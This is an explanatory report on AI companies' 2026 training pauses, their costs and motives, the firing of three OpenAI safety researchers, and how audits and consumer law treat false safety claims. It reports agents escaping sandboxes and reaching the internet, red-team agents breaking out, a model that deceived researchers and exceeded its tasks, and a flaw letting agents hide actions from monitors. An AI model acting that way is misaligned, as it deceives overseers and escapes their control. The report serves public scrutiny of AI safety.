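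### What the companies stopped

| Act | Dates | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first training pause | Two weeks, after the July break-in at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release |
| OpenAI's slowdown on Astra | From 7 August | Internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned run | Until 28 August | One reinforcement learning run |
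| Anthropic's halts | Several weeks, reported on 31 August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments |
| OpenAI's second training pause | 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models |
| OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November | One model |

None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI announced its first, a two-week pause, on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), apparently after it had ended. It told newsletter readers that this was ["not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products"]. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had restarted the large run but was still holding back some smaller experimental ones.

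The second pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to OpenAI's account in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws they had used, cut off internet access and resumed training after 11 days.

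### What the pauses cost

OpenAI did not quantify the costs and delays from its new security work. The closest figure is in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), where experts estimated that investigating the July attack had used $4 million to $15 million of computing. That estimate covers the investigation, not the pause, and even the higher figure is tiny for a company that was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than 80,000 times as much.

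Lost time probably mattered more. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If OpenAI had lost a day of such a lead for each of the 25 days its two training pauses lasted, the lead would have shrunk by about a fifth. The real loss was probably smaller because other research continued, although the hold on the largest run lasted longer than the two weeks.

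The delay from the withheld release is easier to measure. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, depending on when in October OpenAI had planned to launch it. OpenAI lost whatever extra income the better model would have earned in that time. But as Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it had launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before the cancellation.

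OpenAI also gave up some sales of Astra itself by initially letting only a small group of testers use its full hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards sales of AI for cyberdefence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. But treating a product as too dangerous for most customers is good advertising, and OpenAI planned to expand access later.

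The commercial effect of Anthropic's halts is harder to estimate. Pausing a training environment might delay a model by weeks or not at all. Stopping an external evaluation doesn't directly reduce sales, and it can leave a company knowing less about its own model.

### Pauses that followed incidents

Sceptics can point out that both of OpenAI's training pauses came after its agents had escaped. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers on 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Almost any company would have shut the service down at that point, if only to protect its own systems and limit its legal trouble, so the shutdown is weak evidence of concern for anyone else. Keeping some training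 stopped for weeks afterwards is somewhat better evidence.

OpenAI committed to slowing down whenever continuing would be unacceptably risky, and it wrote that it "put this commitment into action" by pausing after the Hugging Face incident. But according to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Both could be true if the company was already planning the safeguards. Planning them before an accident would be better evidence of caution, but the timing of the pause is consistent with a reaction to the incident.

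TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) traces the pause to the escape on 20 September, and OpenAI's count of 11 days gives the same starting date. OpenAI announced the pause five days later, only hours after disclosing a separate incident in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. That timing made the announcement look like damage control. If the pause did begin on 20 September, bad press about the websites may explain when OpenAI talked about it but not why it began, though outsiders have only the company's word for the starting date.

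The August slowdown on Astra is the best evidence of the group. Astra had taken no part in the July attack, and the worrying results came from internal tests, so OpenAI could have kept quiet, but it published its conclusion a day after reaching it, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. The slowdown is still some evidence of intent, because a company can rewrite such a policy when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic had done in February with its pledge to pause. But journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI closely after the July attack, which made breaking its own rules unusually risky.

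GPT-6.1 Astra is a more ambiguous case. Gangwar relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. No outside victim forced OpenAI to withhold the model. But few businesses want to pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so a company indifferent to safety might have withheld it too. OpenAI's explanation fits either a safety motive or a commercial one. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

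### Investors, voters and cheaper rivals

A company that gains from looking careful loses less by pausing than it seems to, which makes a company indifferent to safety more likely to pause. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press in September that the calls for caution seemed meant to win favour with investors before the companies' share listings and the US midterm elections. He expects the largest companies to present themselves as the safest bet and so build a "moat" that keeps smaller competitors out.

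The timing gives this theory only modest support. An executive might publicise a pause because of a listing or an election, but neither explains why a model escaped on 20 September. Investors also dislike delays. OpenAI has since put off its listing until next year. That doesn't refute Rolfes, since a company can seek investors' approval and still decide to wait. Anthropic was days from its own debut when GPT-6.2 came out.

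Sarah Shoker's objection, that talk of existential risk pushes aside present harms, applies more to the companies' speeches than to their pauses. OpenAI paused training because of hacking incidents that had already happened, and announcing the pauses drew more attention to those incidents. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, takes the danger to humanity very seriously but also distrusts the speeches. He told the Associated Press that they "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger.

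Some critics also suspect that the companies want rules that would burden cheaper rivals. For instance, a company that runs its models on its own servers could manage a requirement to monitor every use, but this would be nearly impossible for a company that lets others download its models and run them themselves. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, warned in Tom's Hardware against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable because they "don't have huge moats". Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, finds it suspicious that American companies called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price.

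This is a good reason to examine any rule the companies propose, but it doesn't explain why a company would stop its own training. A company that pauses alone gives its cheaper rivals time to catch up. The suspicion is stronger when companies try to pause together, since each then loses less ground to the others. OpenAI representatives have said they discussed this with companies including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating such pacing "across labs and across countries".

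Von Thun believes that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke attributes the calls for a slowdown to a mixture of safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". An executive can fear his company's models and also notice that the fear is good for business. Evidence that he has a commercial motive makes his conduct a less reliable sign of that fear, but it isn't evidence that he lacks it.

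Defenders add that both companies' chief executives have asked for regulation and for independent tests before release, which they would be unlikely to do if they only wanted to be left alone. But the request puts them at little risk of new constraints while the government is unlikely to grant it, and President Trump has said the country won't be "putting on brakes". Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's own AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and pick the auditors, not calling for more oversight from that centre. Support for a specific bill that would burden OpenAI or Anthropic more than their rivals would be much better evidence of their intent.

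### The three dismissed researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI told AFP on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

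A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said the company had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

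OpenAI replied on 9 October that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. OpenAI didn't say what the breach was, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter about keeping models monitorable and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

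A company that cares about safety might well fire someone for mishandling secrets, since stolen secrets can be dangerous. Inventing that charge to get rid of critics would be strong evidence of bad faith. The public can't yet tell which happened, but parts of the dispute can be checked. The researchers say they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, and those board members and executives could confirm or deny it.

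The dismissals can do damage whatever the reason for them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi argues that OpenAI has lost three good safety researchers and that those who remain will speak less freely. Outsiders would then be less likely to learn whether the next pause was as long or as complete as the company claims.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside audits. So far it hasn't. METR and Redwood Research published new findings about weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems on 22 October, and four outside assessors have since agreed to work with the company. But the publicity had made withdrawal more embarrassing, so this too is only modest evidence of what OpenAI would have done if no one had been watching.

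### Sincerity and safety

People within a company may also have different motives. According to the dismissed researchers, nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. The pauses might reflect the leaders' own fears, pressure from those employees or advice from lawyers, and the company's conduct could be the same in each case. Conduct is a better guide to what a company will do under similar pressure than to why it acted. OpenAI has now stopped training twice after an escape and says it expects to pause again. It would be more informative if it stopped a profitable project when no incident had occurred and no framework required it.

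Proof of good intentions wouldn't show that the pauses worked. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after weeks of security work, and 23 days later another of its models got onto the internet. In October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. When The Straits Times published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, and training had been running again for three weeks.

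## Outside audits and legal liability for false safety claims

When OpenAI resumed training in October, outsiders had to rely on the company's own claim that the repairs had worked. A company has more reason to make accurate claims if a regulator can punish false ones, and the public doesn't have to trust the company as much if an auditor can check what it says.

### When exaggeration becomes deception

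The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main regulator of misleading business claims in the United States. In a policy statement to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that anyone was misled or that the company meant to mislead them.

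The FTC presumes that claims are material if they significantly involve health or safety. In a 1972 case against the tyre maker Firestone, it said it required "scrupulous accuracy" in advertising about safety.

The word "reasonably" protects companies from liability for silly misreadings, so a bakery can sell Danish pastry made in Ohio. But a claim can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if most people understand it correctly. The word "aligned" could easily do this. A researcher may take it to mean that a model did well on certain tests, while a shopkeeper may take it to mean that the model will never act against his wishes. The FTC judges a claim aimed at specialists by what specialists know, so the same sentence might be acceptable in a system card but deceptive on a billboard.

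The FTC also treats a factual claim as deceptive if the company had no reasonable basis for it when it made the claim, because making the claim implies that the company has one. A company can therefore break the law with a claim that later turns out to be true. This helps regulators, who may find it easier to show that a company never ran a test than to show that its model is dangerous.

Vague praise usually carries little legal risk, because the FTC generally ignores boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously and opinions that a company honestly holds. "We take safety seriously" is an example, since no experiment could disprove it, though it would become risky if internal emails showed that the executives didn't believe it. "Tested free of bias" is riskier because it contains two factual claims, that somebody ran a test and that the test found no bias. A seller with no test records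 is exposed to liability even if its software treats everyone alike.

Many AI slogans fall between these two. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which its lawyers could defend as a boast. The FTC rejected that defence from the seller of a television antenna advertised as an "electronic miracle". It thought the phrase, along with the seller's other exaggerations, would persuade people that the antenna was better than its rivals. "Aligned" is harder to excuse than "miracle" because OpenAI measures alignment and publishes the results, so customers have reason to think the slogan is based on those results.

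A long system card full of caveats wouldn't necessarily protect the company either. The FTC considers the overall impression a claim gives, and has held that accurate small print may not correct a false headline, since people may read only the headline. A literally true figure can also deceive if the company leaves out something customers need to interpret it. For example, an advertisement citing the 82% fall in Astra's misconduct would be risky if it didn't mention that the fall was smaller in the setting most customers use.

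The FTC says it is cautious about bringing cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, because a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. AI safety is nearly the opposite case, because someone can use a chatbot every day for a year without learning how it would respond to a person planning an attack.

### The IntelliVision case

IntelliVision makes facial recognition software that other companies build into products such as home security systems, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Consent Order Against IntelliVision for False or Misleading Claims*. The company claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim.

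When the FTC made its order final the next month, it explained that the complaint also covered IntelliVision's claims that the software had been trained on millions of faces and couldn't be fooled by a photograph or video. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* puts the real training set at images of about 100,000 people and reports that NIST's test results undermined the company's claims.

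The order forbids IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or how well it works for people of different sexes, ethnicities and skin tones. The company can say its software is unbiased only if it has "competent and reliable testing", according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). These limits last 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

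No amount of testing could support "zero bias". Suppose an auditor runs 300 random checks on women's faces and 300 on men's, and the software makes no mistakes. If its true error rate for women were 1%, it would still pass all 300 checks about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* tests without a mistake support an upper limit of about 3/*n*, so a limit of one error in a million would take about three million such tests. IntelliVision could lawfully have published its error rate for each group and the number of tests, which would also have been more useful to a buyer.

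The FTC's order restricts what IntelliVision can say about its facial recognition software, but the company can still sell the same software to the same customers. IntelliVision settled, so no court decided whether its claims were false. The case is a good guide to which claims the FTC will challenge, but it doesn't show that the challenge made the software more accurate for anyone.

### The investigations of 2026

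On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told ABC News that the agency was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts.

Two weeks later, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the demands covered security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials matter most for safety-washing, because a break-in by a company's agents doesn't in itself deceive a consumer. To prove deception, the FTC would have to compare what a company told its customers with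 what its records show. It can also pursue unfair practices, which don't require a false statement.

On 26 October the FTC demanded that Anthropic executives testify. The same day, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). By 4 November the FTC had not announced formal action against either company or a date for the testimony.

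FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters in September that records showed the systems in these incidents were following instructions, not acting on their own. That view would make it harder for a company to blame a rogue machine. It fits poorly with the Hugging Face attack, where some agents noted that their actions were probably unauthorised, but a company can be responsible for a poorly contained agent whether or not it was following instructions.

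The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October have gone further than the FTC. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they filed separately under their own consumer protection laws, and that their complaints allege OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. The states want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas also wants to restrict advanced AI testing until OpenAI has more safeguards in place.

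Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports another allegation, that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT gets adequate safety testing. The states may find this one hard to prove, because the two sides could agree on every test OpenAI ran and still disagree about whether the tests were adequate. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It introduced a version for teenagers in August, and the states' evidence may all be older than that. If so, the new version affects what OpenAI should do now, but not whether its earlier advertising was true.

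State cases can be expensive. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement included stronger safety measures for children.

### Laws on catastrophic risk

Consumer law is poorly suited to claims about catastrophic risk. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with homework may not care whether its maker would pause training at a certain level of danger, so a false promise to pause might not affect what they buy. The promise is more likely to mislead politicians, employees and people living near its maker's data centres, who may not be customers.

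California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or loss of control.

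Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a frontier safety framework, and must not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek up to $1 million for each violation. He told TheWrap in September that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic.

SB 53 makes an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were also reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerely believing an absurd claim is no defence. This is a sensible compromise on intent, because a company can be wrong about a new model without breaking the law but can't escape liability by not looking at the evidence.

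The European Union relies more on inspection. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include giving the Commission misleading information or refusing access to a model. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. But these rules cover false information given to the regulator, so an exaggerated slogan on a website wouldn't break them unless the company repeated it to the Commission.

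Laws against false statements and laws that enforce a company's own promises can both encourage companies to be vague. Outside checks on those statements reduce this problem. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual independent audits, which could show whether a company's statements are true before anyone is harmed.

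### What an auditor needs

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside experts verify the safety claims of leading AI developers, using secure access to information the public can't see. For example, a company might claim that its AI agent never buys anything without the user's permission.

The auditor first needs enough access. With an ordinary account, she could give the agent shopping tasks and see what it does, but she couldn't tell whether the company had trained it on similar tasks or whether customers had already complained about surprise purchases. To find out, she would need the training data, records of real use and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting trade secrets by, for example, letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive files at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement.

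An auditor also has to be independent. Suppose each of five auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a bad agent, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a company hires all five to audit a bad agent and publishes only the best report, it has a 67% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Standard contracts could stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor in this way. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They think it is urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

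The audit needs a standard that defines failure. For example, it should specify whether a purchase counts as unauthorised if the user approved a £20 lamp and the agent bought one for £22. If the company decides this after seeing the results, it can choose a definition that excludes the failures. The auditor should also be free to choose her own measures. The pymetrics auditors were not free to question the four-fifths rule, so they could say only that the company had applied it correctly.

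Finally, people must be able to read the audit's results. Under the proposal, the public might get a redacted report, while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator get the full one. Each report would state what the auditor examined, how confident they are in their conclusions, and what would make those conclusions out of date. An update to the agent could outdate them within days, so Brundage and colleagues want automatic checks between the main audits.

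One proposal grades audits by four "AI Assurance Levels". The first, which it describes as the best of current practice, depends heavily on information from the company. The second involves more access and a broader look at the company. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the third and fourth aren't feasible yet. So even a good audit today can't assure the public that a determined company hasn't hidden something important. The voluntary accord asks its signatories to hire an outside auditor or evaluator, but a company could do that with an audit below the second level.

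The proposal also covers a company's internal use of its models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The Hugging Face attack, six months after publication, supported including internal use, because the agents responsible were running in an internal OpenAI test. An auditor who examined only OpenAI's public products would have had no reason to look at that test.

Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could gain business if audits became common. That is a reason to ask for evidence that audits of this kind reduce harm, and nobody has that evidence yet. But people who have tried to assess AI companies know best what information the companies refused to give them.

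### Audits that give false assurance

Goodman and Trehu (2022) warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that a weak audit can be worse than none. If the audit has no clear standard, a company can claim credit for being audited without fixing anything, and people may trust a harmful system more. They call this "audit washing". One example came from New York City's hiring law, when a vendor cited a thin audit as proof that its software had no bias.

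Suppose a bank is wary of an AI agent and has an employee approve every payment the agent makes. The agent's maker commissions an audit of whether it refuses to help with fraud, then advertises it as "independently audited for safety". The bank stops reviewing the payments. The auditor did honest work but didn't test for mistaken payments, and the bank now has less protection against them.

Goodman and Trehu propose making clear who conducts an audit, what they examine, why, and by what standard. In the bank's case, a single sentence saying that the audit covered only fraud might have been enough, if it appeared where customers would see it. The FTC would apply its usual test to the advertisement, and "independently audited for safety" could mislead a reasonable bank even though an independent audit took place.

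Disclosure doesn't help if the auditor is careless or too eager to please. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. The government would approve the new body's standards. The body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so an auditor who passed every client would risk losing them all.

Legal pressure on assessors could go too far, because fewer will agree to examine a company if they fear that its misconduct will bring them legal trouble. METR is part of the FTC's industry-wide investigation, according to Infobae, and Curi's source said that outside organisations would receive demands for documents later. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for assessors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. This would protect an auditor who missed a well-hidden fault,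 but not one who approved an agent without testing it.
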